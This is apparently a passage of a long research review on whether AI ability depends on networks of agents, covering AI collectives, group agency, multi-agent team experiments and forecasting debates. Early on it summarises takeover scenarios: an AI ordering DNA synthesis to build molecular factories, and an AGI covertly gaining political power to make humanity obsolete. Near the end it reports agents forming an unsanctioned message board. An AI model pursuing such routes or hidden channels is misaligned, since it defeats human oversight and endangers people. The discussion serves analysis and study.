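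An AI can set itself useful exercises when something other than its own opinion can check the results. In programming, running the code can do this, but medicine would need patients or a very good simulation. The rapid gains that METR found on checkable tasks fit this pattern.

### Three strengths of self-sufficiency

An AI could be self-sufficient in weaker or stronger senses. It might *work without human colleagues*, finishing complicated projects with equipment and electricity that people provide. It might also *improve without human colleagues*, making the discoveries it would otherwise learn from them. Or it might *survive without the human economy*, supplying its own power, replacement chips and raw materials.

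The argument from specialists' knowledge mainly supports the claim that an AI could work without human colleagues, at least in fields where people have recorded what they know. Kosoy's point about scaling supports this too, because it suggests that one very good mind could replace a large team on a single problem. AlphaGo Zero is evidence that an AI could improve without colleagues, but only where it is easy to practice and to check the results. The comparison with chimpanzees suggests more broadly that a better mind could make discoveries no human team would make, though it doesn't show how such a mind would get its data.

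None of the four arguments shows that an AI could survive without the human economy. AlphaGo Zero ran on Google's chips and electricity, and a model that had read every book about chipmaking would still need a factory to make chips. Yudkowsky does describe a way for an AI that starts out dependent on human technology to become self-sufficient. The AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories, and then makes its own processors and other infrastructure.

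The scenario assumes that molecular factories are possible and that a sufficiently clever AI could design them without years of failed experiments. When Yudkowsky wrote it, he treated predicting protein structures as an important step. AI systems can now do that well for most proteins, but nobody has used them to build molecular factories. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the later steps, though it doesn't refute him, because those systems are specialised tools and not superintelligences.

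Kosoy suggests a route that needs no new physics. An AGI could use charisma and political skill to become a world leader while secretly preparing to make humanity obsolete. In the meantime, people would keep its power stations running and might build the machines that would later replace human workers. The AGI would have enormous power over the human economy long before it could survive without that economy.

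## Would many copies of one AI be one agent or a society?

The arguments so far mostly compare a single AI with a society of people. But a company that had trained a capable AI would probably run thousands of copies, and they could work together with much less of the teaching, hiring and slow conversation that human networks rely on.

The labels "network-constrained" and "fully individual" fit many copies of one AI poorly, because the choice between them depends on how we count agents. Suppose 10,000 copies had their own power station, mines and chip factories. With the same equipment and programs, they might be fully individual if we count them as one agent, but network-constrained if we count them as 10,000, since each copy depends on the others.

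### Copies that can play any role

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argues that even developers who train a single AGI will have strong incentives to copy it, because copies get more work done. If the work produces new knowledge, the developers will also want the copies to share it. Ngo calls the result a collective AGI, borrowing "collective" from Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence".

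The members of such a collective might start out identical, and each would be generally intelligent, so any member could take on any role. Ngo contrasts this with Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's model of many linked AI systems that each handle a limited kind of task. A collective AGI would divide labour without permanent specialists. If it suddenly needed more accountants, some of its programmers could switch to accounting.

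Ngo expects that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because evolution shaped the parts of a brain to fit each other. A group's advantage is that it can reorganise itself. Good rules for a debate, for example, make it easier to tell which side is right, and a collective AGI could keep improving its rules.

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson replies that many of the reasons human brains are hard to modify don't apply to AIs. If an AGI could easily rearrange its own internals, one large mind might be as flexible as a group.

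Hobson also doubts that the line between one AI and many "carves reality at the joints". He suggests a few ways to make it clearer. One is to ask whether the AIs have different final goals, so that one might need to hide its plans from another. Another is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still pursue goals. Identical copies that all want the same thing are one agent by the first test, but many by the second if each can run alone.

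Another commenter, Wei Dai, had argued that AGI would drastically increase economies of scale. Ngo answered that differences in intelligence between AGIs would probably matter more than lower coordination costs, since such differences already matter a lot among humans. If he is right, a large collective could still lose to a smaller group of more intelligent AGIs. He also expected people to object to giving one AGI all their resources without knowing whether it shared their aims.

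### When is a group an agent?

Philosophers have worked on a similar question about companies and states. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on his 2011 book with Philip Pettit and gives three conditions for being an agent:

1. It has representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals".
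3. It can act in pursuit of those goals in line with those beliefs.

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit count something as an agent if and only if it meets all three of these conditions. To decide whether a group meets them, List asks whether we need to attribute beliefs and goals to the group itself to explain what it does. We don't need to for pedestrians on a street. He also excludes workers on strike because, although they act together, we can explain the strike by what each worker wants.

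A human firm usually counts as an agent. Its accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its targets serve as goals, and it can act by signing contracts and building factories. Its managers may disagree bitterly about its direction, but List says the firm is still an agent as long as we need to treat it as one to explain its behaviour.

Whether 10,000 copies of one model with a shared memory would meet the three conditions depends on what they are doing. The shared memory could give them common beliefs but not a common goal. If each copy is helping a different customer, the group is more like 10,000 consultants who use the same library. Two copies might even be advising opposite sides in a lawsuit. If the copies are instead designing one aircraft, dividing the work and changing their plans as results come in, the group seems to meet all three conditions.

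A market of different AI systems would probably not be an agent, because it has no goal of its own and we can explain its movements by what the buyers and sellers want. Its prices do contain information about what is scarce, which is a little like having beliefs. It might also solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, so a network can be extremely capable without being an agent.

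On this account, a collective of copies could be both one agent and a society, just as a firm is both an agent and a group of people. It might become an agent or stop being one several times a day as its tasks change. For forecasting, what the collective needs from outside and how quickly it can grow matter more than whether it counts as one agent.

### Firms staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from early 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a future Google in which AIs do every job. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer's message. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn.

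The firm could copy successful teams as well as individuals. If one small group worked unusually well together, a thousand copies of it could take on a thousand projects. Patel also borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who says that human corporations evolve slowly because they can't replicate themselves. An excellent automated company could create another with the same workers and culture, so good ways of organising work might spread much faster.

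Patel asks why such a firm would buy anything from another. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist to avoid the costs of arranging everything through the market, and that they grow when their internal costs fall. Patel therefore expects automated firms to be much larger than today's. He doesn't think one firm must absorb the whole economy, though, because its planners would still need an outside measure of success, which in a market comes from profits and losses. Copying doesn't remove this dependence on others, because even if Mega-Sundar simulated its customers, it would have to sell them something to find out whether the simulation was right.

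Patel also claims that employees in such a firm would never work against its interests, since they'd all be copies of the same AI. This is less convincing, because he also expects the copies to specialise and learn different things. A copy rewarded for closing sales might come to want something different from one rewarded for avoiding lawsuits. He does expect a worse conflict between the firm's AI managers and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what the firm was doing.

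Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) also treats the structure of firms with very capable AI as an open question, and proposes research on it.

### General ability spread across many agents

Patel's firm has a centre, but Genewein and colleagues think AGI collectives could also work without one. In a centralised collective, perhaps made of copies of one AI, a coordinator gathers information and plans for everyone. In a decentralised one, many different AIs trade with each other, and prices and auctions direct the work. Genewein and colleagues expect different situations to favour different forms, much as some human work happens inside firms and some through trade between firms.

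All of these accounts start with AIs that are already generally intelligent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general ability might first appear in a group of AIs that each lack it. They call this a patchwork AGI and illustrate it with agents producing a financial report. One agent takes charge and asks another to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The agent in charge then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

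The example is weaker than it looks, because one capable agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could also write the report. The group can do more than its members mostly because it has a full set of tools.

Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect patchworks. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. This is a good reason to expect many different agents, but a weaker reason to expect them to add up to general intelligence, because each agent might simply do its own job. For that, they would also need a way to find each other and divide up unfamiliar problems. Tomašev and colleagues point to new communication standards for agents as a step towards this.

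A patchwork might include people too. If the AIs set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow tasks, such as repairing a machine, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the system as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

### Do copies have anything to teach each other?

Genewein and colleagues say that human groups seem to be intelligent for two main reasons. Working in parallel lets them do more than one person has time for, and diversity lets them combine skills and ideas that no single member has. Copies of one AI are clearly suited to parallel work. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question whether the copies can also benefit from diversity.

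Copies tend to share blind spots, and a little statistics shows how much this could matter. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate the cost of a bridge. They are all equally accurate on average, and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and 10,000 advisers are worth 10,000 independent ones. If *r* is 0.2, an illustrative value, 100 advisers are worth 4.8 independent ones and 10,000 are worth only 5. Replacing half of the 10,000 with copies of a different model, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would raise this to about 10, which is a far larger gain than thousands of extra copies of the first model would bring.

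A shared memory could make the problem worse. If one copy records the wrong price for steel, all the others may use it. Keeping some copies apart for a while might help, as it did in Derex and Boyd's experiment with partly connected groups.

Shared blind spots matter less when the work divides into separate tasks with results that can be checked. If 10,000 copies each test a different molecule, they don't need different opinions, because their assignments already differ and the tests show which molecules work. But if training has led the model to overlook a whole class of molecules, the copies might never think to test them.

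Patel cites Henrich and expects the enormous populations of automated firms to produce more innovations, partly through lucky mistakes. But in Henrich's model, exact copying would remove the lucky mistakes along with the losses. With no copying loss (*a*) and no variation in results (*b*), its formula gives no change from one generation to the next, however large the population, so the collective would keep its skills but would not improve them by copying alone.

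Improvements would have to come from deliberate experiments and new inventions, which Patel also expects. Copies can try different things if they have different instructions or experiences. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI could rapidly replay many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist, which its operators could copy as often as they needed. Much of human diversity arises without planning, because no two people can live the same life. An AI collective would have to create diversity deliberately and avoid losing it whenever the copies merged what they had learned.

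### Forecasting a network of AIs

An AI collective is a network, so the claim that ability grows through networks could be entirely right about it, but the history of human networks might still be a poor guide to how fast the collective would grow. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, and each new person needs many years of education. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, it would be possible to run 10 billion copies of a present-day AI for every one that can run now. This assumes that the trends continue and that none of the extra compute is used for larger models instead.

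Adding copies doesn't necessarily increase ability in proportion. Genewein and colleagues think a collective's capabilities might grow in proportion to its size, or even faster, but on some tasks they could hardly grow at all because the copies share errors. Physical experiments would also take as long as before. Even so, a network that can add a million trained members in a day has no close precedent among firms or nations. Hall's fast-growing community of AIs would be such a network.

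History seems more useful for understanding how the collective connects to the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues compare the adoption of AI agents with that of electricity and information technology, where firms first had to reorganise and measured productivity suffered before it rose. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents to businesses stays expensive, but they think it could become complex very quickly if common standards make connecting almost free.

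A patchwork AGI could also be hard to notice, and a forecaster who tested only individual models could miss it entirely. Skills might accumulate gradually across many agents, or a better program for dividing up tasks might suddenly make existing agents far more capable as a group, without anyone releasing a better model. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents can complete.

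## What do experiments with current AI systems show?

Researchers have compared teams of AI agents with single agents on tasks such as financial analysis, programming and crafting objects in Minecraft. Better results from teams using the same amount of computing would support the claim that an AI's ability depends on a network of other agents. If a single agent did as well, AIs would seem to depend less on working with others than people do. Neither result would show that an AI could manage without human society, because all these systems run on computers that people build and power.

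### Do teams beat single agents?

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes its own product, a team of AI agents in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several subagents to look into different parts of it at once, and combines what they find. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

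The team also used far more computing. Anthropic says that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% improvement is therefore weak evidence that agents gain from working together, since a single agent given more tokens might have achieved much of it.

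But a single agent can't always use a bigger budget, because its working memory, called a context window, has a fixed size. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside the window because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, and each subagent has its own window. This limit is a little like each person having only one brain, and it is a reason to use teams of agents until developers find a way around it.

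Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove the advantage of extra computing. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their answers together.
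- *Centralized* teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked it.
- *Decentralized* teams debated until they agreed.
- *Hybrid* teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion as well.

The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team did on each set of tasks, compared with one agent.

| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
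| Finding information online | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third assessed a firm's operations. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. A single agent did this in three steps. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages. Most of the job was sequential, so by Amdahl's law extra agents could do little to speed it up.

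The finance result is fairly strong evidence for the network-constrained view, because even the worst type of team beat the single agent by more than 50%. The Minecraft result is about equally strong evidence that working with other agents can hurt performance.

### Teams that only reason

When a task consists only of reasoning, a single agent seems to do at least as well as a team. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team, using four models and the same limit on thinking tokens for every system. They used questions that take several steps to answer. An example of such a question is who the mayor is of the town where a certain author was born.

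With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% correct and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams had a clear advantage only with 100 tokens, too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. Debating teams did slightly better in a few cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, but the differences were within the margin of error.

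Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Call the correct answer *Y*, everything the single agent can see *C*, and the messages that team members pass to each other *M*. The team produces its messages from *C*, so a result called the data processing inequality applies:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of a document can lose information about the answer but can't contain more of it than the document. So an agent that makes perfect use of everything in *C* should do at least as well as one that sees only its colleagues' messages.

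The inequality is correct, but it doesn't cover much of what teams do. It accounts for the information available but not for the effort of using it. A chess position contains everything needed to find the best move, yet most players won't find it. The argument also holds only if no team member learns anything new. It doesn't apply when a subagent finds a company filing the lead agent has never seen, which may be why teams did so much better at finance than at these questions.

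Tran and Kiela then tested what happens when a single agent has trouble using its input. They replaced some of the text given to Qwen3, a Chinese model, with random words. With 30% of the text replaced, the single agent did better than a team that worked through the problem in stages, but with 70% replaced, the team did better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. This is moderate evidence for the individual side, because it suggests that such teams mostly make up for a weakness in the model. But the experiment covered only text questions, and the agents had no search tools.

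The two approaches also made different mistakes. On 1,175 of the harder questions, only the single agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 124, only the team was right on 72, and both were right on 265. A system that always chose the correct answer when either approach found it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Adding a second approach can therefore improve the score, but only if the system can recognise the better answer.

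### Do better models need fewer colleagues?

Kim, Gu and colleagues argue that teams help less as single agents improve. They estimate that once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%, adding agents tends to make the results worse. On the software and command-line tasks, 94% of the combinations of model and task set fitted this rule. If they are right, AI models may stop needing to work in teams as they improve.

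The rule fits some of the other results badly. Single agents succeeded at 63% of the office tasks, but debating teams did 6% better. Single agents succeeded at only 34% of the command-line tasks, but teams with a coordinator did 19% worse.

The study's 260 combinations also come from only six sets of tasks, so they aren't 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim, Gu and colleagues allowed for this, the direct test of whether extra agents help less where one agent does well was no longer statistically significant. They still call the turning point their most robust finding, but the link between a task's single-agent success rate and how well systems do on it in general held up best. That link is unsurprising and doesn't show whether a team is worth having.

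The effect may well be real, since Kim, Gu and colleagues cite other researchers who found that teams add less as models get better. But it wouldn't show that the best AIs will work alone. When a model gets good at today's tasks, people give it harder ones, on which it may score below 45% again.

### How many agents are useful?

The same study includes a formula for how much reasoning a team does in total:

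*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

*T* is the number of rounds of reasoning and *n* is the number of agents. The formula gives about 69 rounds for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent in the experiments needed about 7. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the number of rounds grows faster than the number of agents. With a fixed budget, each agent in a larger team has less left for the problem itself, and Kim, Gu and colleagues think this becomes a serious limit beyond three or four agents.

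This formula can't safely be extended to a company of 10,000 copies. It rests on averages for five ways of organising agents, and teams of three needed anywhere from 11 to 26 rounds depending on how they communicated. When the researchers tried teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for agents that build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams the extra tokens used for coordination outweighed the savings. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.) This result measures token use, so a larger team might still produce better software. There is also no accepted general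 law for team size. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that Qian and colleagues proposed that performance follows an S-shaped curve as agents join, but that Wang and colleagues saw no universal pattern.

The ideal team size of seven or eight is weak evidence against the network view. Henrich's model of cumulative culture needs hundreds or thousands of learners, but these experiments hardly test that model. They measure how well a team does on one task, whereas a human population benefits from its size by building up skills over generations. Eight people with one afternoon to solve a puzzle wouldn't gain much from another thousand members either.

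Anthropic describes one small case that is closer to cumulative culture. Its engineers gave an agent a tool with a faulty description. The agent tried the tool dozens of times, worked out what went wrong and rewrote the description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, without having to repeat the first agent's trials. This is only weak support for the network side, because it is a single example from a company's own account.

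### Why teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of AI teams at work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the 14 kinds of failure they found. Some teams had unclear instructions or roles. In others, the agents misunderstood each other, pursued conflicting aims, or didn't properly check the work.

Anthropic's early agents had similar problems. Some started 50 subagents to answer a simple question. In one search about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reduced these problems by teaching the lead agent to give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries.

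Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve all this. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they point out that even organisations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if they are badly structured. If they are right, AI teams will need something like good institutions, as human groups do. That supports the network side's account of how groups succeed, but it is also a reason to avoid groups where possible, since using a single agent avoids misunderstandings between agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

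Discussion doesn't always correct mistakes. The same paper describes research on debating agents in which pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view. But in the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams whose agents worked independently succeeded on only 37% of tasks overall, compared with 48% for debating teams and 47% for single agents.

If copies of one model share blind spots, a team of different models might do better. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web-browsing tasks. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. This is some evidence against the value of diversity, but many of the mixed teams replaced a strong agent with a weaker one. Mixing is more likely to help when the models are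 equally good and make different mistakes.

### Is one model secretly a group?

A single AI model might already contain something like a team. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and these often read like an argument, with questions, objections and changes of mind. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that this is why the models reason well. (James Evans, who also co-wrote the essay predicting that AI will be plural and social, is one of the authors.)

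Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to similar models without special training in reasoning. Another AI model then counted how often each train of thought contained questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between viewpoints, or attempts to reconcile them. After adjusting for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

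The AI judge also estimated how many different voices were present. Kim, Lai and colleagues checked these estimates by giving the judge transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates correlated strongly with the true numbers of speakers (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would count one person who questions their own reasoning aloud as one voice or two.

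#### Turning up the conversation

The researchers also ran a causal test on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, because counting voices can't show that they improve the reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns. One pattern was active mostly in conversation, around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

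Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and led to more self-questioning and more changes of perspective. Strengthening other randomly chosen conversational patterns gave accuracy only about 4 percentage points higher than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation.

This is good evidence that the surprise pattern affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that the effect is social. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results far more often, which helps people working alone too. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement, though this depends on whether the AI judge counted those habits correctly. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%. We might expect a larger drop if the model relied heavily on this kind of internal conversation,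 although other patterns could have compensated.

A training experiment also supports this idea. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, yet its reasoning began to include self-questioning and conflicting approaches. Before this training, they also gave some models example dialogues to learn from and gave others monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 training steps, the Qwen models that had started with dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for those that had started with monologues. For another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Conversational reasoning therefore seems to help small models on this kind of puzzle, though a Qwen model that had seen neither kind of example eventually caught up with the one that had started with dialogues.

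#### Is it a social process?

Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the model is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. They note that the distinction is less clear under some theories of human thought, in which people learn to reason by internalising conversations with others.

This difference matters to the dispute about networks because the voices in a train of thought all come from one model with one set of training data. They are more like a person listing objections to her own plan. None can have visited a factory that the others haven't seen, and none could carry on if the others stopped. Human colleagues are useful partly because they know different things, and these voices differ much less in what they know.

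If the finding holds up, it supports the network account of where models' ability comes from, but the individual account of how they work after training. Models may have learned to argue with themselves from records of people arguing with each other. Once trained, though, a model that can criticize its own reasoning has less need of outside critics. This might also help explain why Tran and Kiela found that single agents did about as well as debating teams with the same budget.

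### The comparison with human groups

Many arguments for AI teams rely on an analogy with people. Anthropic, for example, says that human societies have become far more capable in the information age because of their collective intelligence and ability to coordinate, and that groups of agents can likewise accomplish far more than individuals. The scientist Petter Holme criticises this kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to an essay by Evans and colleagues in *Science*.

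Holme argues that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that the two may now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents that learned from human knowledge might get stuck where people are stuck. He says that nobody knows whether this is so, and that researchers should find out instead of relying on analogies with human society.

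Holme is right about the analogy, and the experiments show agents helping each other on some tasks and hindering each other on others. His suggestion that the forces might cancel out has less support, since science may be slowing only because the remaining problems are harder. He himself says that AI agents need not remain a model of human society.

### How far do agents get without people?

Agents can replace human colleagues at some kinds of work before others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another test of one paper with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

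This is moderate evidence that agents could do the technical work of research without human colleagues but still lacked some of the judgment the research required. But two papers are a very small sample, and the people who judged them had their own ideas about how to answer the same questions.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that people notice problems that agents miss. Human testers found that its early research agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Anthropic then added advice about source quality to the agents' instructions. An agent could follow that advice without further help, but people had to find the problem first.

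In July 2026, Jarred Sumner supervised many agents as they ported Bun, the JavaScript software he created. This suggests that a project can need very few people when agents do most of the work, though it doesn't show that the agents could have managed without him. Agents can also organise themselves without being told to. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had formed an unsanctioned message board.

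## Can an outside view say anything about a kind of agent that has never existed?

The agents in these experiments all relied on people for power, chips and assignments, so nobody can count how often a self-sufficient agent improves quickly, slowly or not at all. A forecaster who wants an outside view of such an agent has to use other cases, such as past inventions, economies or predictions. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether this is legitimate.

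### The exchange of 2005

The argument began on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted a review by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who wrote that people overwhelmingly prefer the inside view and often become overconfident as a result. Entrepreneurs, for example, are often far more optimistic about their chances than the success rate of new businesses justifies. Hanson asked whether people also overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might come about instead of checking how long similar ones took.

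Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He thought an outside view needs data that are close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that the cases come from the same source and don't affect each other, like repeated tosses of one coin. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive.

This standard seems too strict. The curriculum teams that Fox remembered can't have been identical, but their record was still a much better guide than the team's own plans. Car insurers predict claims well even though drivers differ in many ways. But past frequencies become less informative as the past cases resemble the new one less, and AI differs greatly from most proposed comparisons.

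Hanson then suggested a class for events that seem to have no class. It would contain every case in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it. Counting how often those events happened and how long they took would give an estimate even to someone who knew nothing else about the event in question. A statistician could refine the estimate by accounting for other features of the predictions.

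This is a clever move, because AI may have no precedents but there are many past predictions about unprecedented things. But Hanson didn't have the data for such a count, and it would mix predictions of Moon landings with predictions of perpetual motion machines, so it would mostly measure how far to trust people who make such predictions. That is useful to know before hearing someone's argument but less useful afterwards, since it can't separate good arguments from bad ones.

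Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he picked the class, and asked why he hadn't used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of such predictions, whereas Kahneman had only needed to ask Fox. Whoever compiled a list would have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember the examples that suited their thesis.

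This is the best point in the exchange, but it counts more against choosing a reference class carelessly than against using one. Researchers could write the inclusion rules first, then ask someone with no opinion about AI to collect the cases. Inside views have the same weakness, because people who want a certain answer can also be selective about the causes they consider.

Hanson replied the same day with a passage from Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who warn that people treat important decisions as unique even when relevant statistics are available. He added that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgment. But researchers tested those formulas on problems where they could check many predictions against what happened, so we can't infer from their results how well a crude formula does with only two or three past cases.

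### Sleep, death and candles

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death, just as waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. He concludes that our souls must exist in the house of Hades. Phaecrinon, an invented character, objects that death and sleep are different things. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his project won't be late because his programmers are better. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light itself again.

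Phaecrinon thinks the outside view works for writing textbooks and Christmas shopping, because people have done these things many times in much the same circumstances. The inside view works for engineers who understand every part of what they are building. The designers of the first spacecraft to land people on the Moon, for example, had no statistics on earlier crewed landings to use. Neither view may work well for a new and poorly understood process. But he thinks two people who disagree about causes can at least work out where they disagree, while people who each start from a different "self-evident" reference class have no way to continue the argument.

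Plato's best reply is that the engineers still assume each screw will behave as screws have behaved before. Real forecasts often combine a causal model of how the parts fit together with a track record for each part. Forecasters could treat a self-sufficient AI the same way. They have no statistics on such agents, but they do have them on how long it takes to build a chip factory or test a drug. An AI that needed either would have to wait or find a faster method.

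Phaecrinon is too hopeful about arguments over causes. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on such arguments, and neither persuaded the other.

### Using the past to forecast a break with it

Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue partly in response to a blog post from the day before, in which Hanson used an outside view of the "singularity" to argue that the world economy might soon double every week or two. This was unusual, because people mostly use outside views to argue that nothing dramatic will happen.

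Hanson had developed the idea some years earlier. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into eras in which the economy, or something like it, doubled at a roughly constant rate. Each new era began when a much faster kind of growth took over. The table combines the paper's figures with the rounder ones in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum.

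| Era | What grew | Time to double | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | 16 | – |
| Hunting and gathering | Human population | About 230,000 years | 9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | World output | About 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | World output | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 | About 60 times |

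Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will be like the earlier ones. If growth speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250 again, he writes, the economy will double in a week to a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range fits better with a doubling time of 6.3 years, which his earlier paper estimates industrial growth is approaching. The economy had already doubled more times in the industrial era than in the hunting or farming eras, so a transition might be overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, Hanson expects the next era by around 2075.

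An outside view can predict a sudden acceleration, depending on what the forecaster chooses to count. A forecaster who counts years will expect more of the same, because almost every year since 1950 has been much like the one before, but one who counts eras in the same history will expect another jump, because each era ended in one. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, argues more cautiously in a report on explosive growth that because growth has sped up before, about 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out its speeding up again.

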